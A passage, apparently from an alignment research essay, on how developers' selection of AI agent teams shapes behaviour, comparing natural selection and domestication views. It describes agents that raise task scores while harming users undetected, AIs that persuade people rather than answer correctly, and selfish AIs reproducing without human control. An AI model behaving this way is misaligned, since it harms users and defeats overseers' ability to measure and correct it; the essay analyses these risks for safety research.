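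The developer also copies something different. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a reward network of 14 numbers passed from one round of selection to the next and kept shaping what the policies learned. A developer who keeps the best team would more likely copy its trained models, instructions and tools. This preserves behaviour that worked on past projects, but it may not include a reward that would teach a new model to cooperate. Training every agent on the team's result differs from both approaches because it can be done without selecting between teams.

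In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to act on AI systems like natural selection and favour selfish ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, Friederich and Boudry reply that AI development is more like the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems to copy and can select for obedience. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human control could be very dangerous. Domestication seems the better comparison while developers choose which systems to copy, but their choices still favour whatever behaviour raises the score they select on.

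Suppose one team completes 90 tasks without harming anyone, while another completes 95 and does 10 units of harm to its users. A developer who counts only tasks will copy the second team. Subtracting more than 0.5 points per unit of harm, with each task worth one point, would reverse the choice. If the developer can detect only a fifth of the harm, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 points per detected unit, and if the developer detects none of it, no penalty is large enough. Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve this because, as Byrnes points out, an AI that aims to please people with its answers will try to convince them, whether or not the answers are correct.

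A developer could let people take part in the groups and count their returns towards each group's score. Selection could then favour agents that help people, but only because the developer had chosen to count people's returns. An AI's relatedness to a person would be zero, so without that choice, Hamilton's rule implies that no benefit to the person could make up for the AI's own loss. A developer who could measure people's welfare well enough to include it in the score could also put it directly into the agents' reward. Evolution might still help find a version of that reward that agents learn from more easily.
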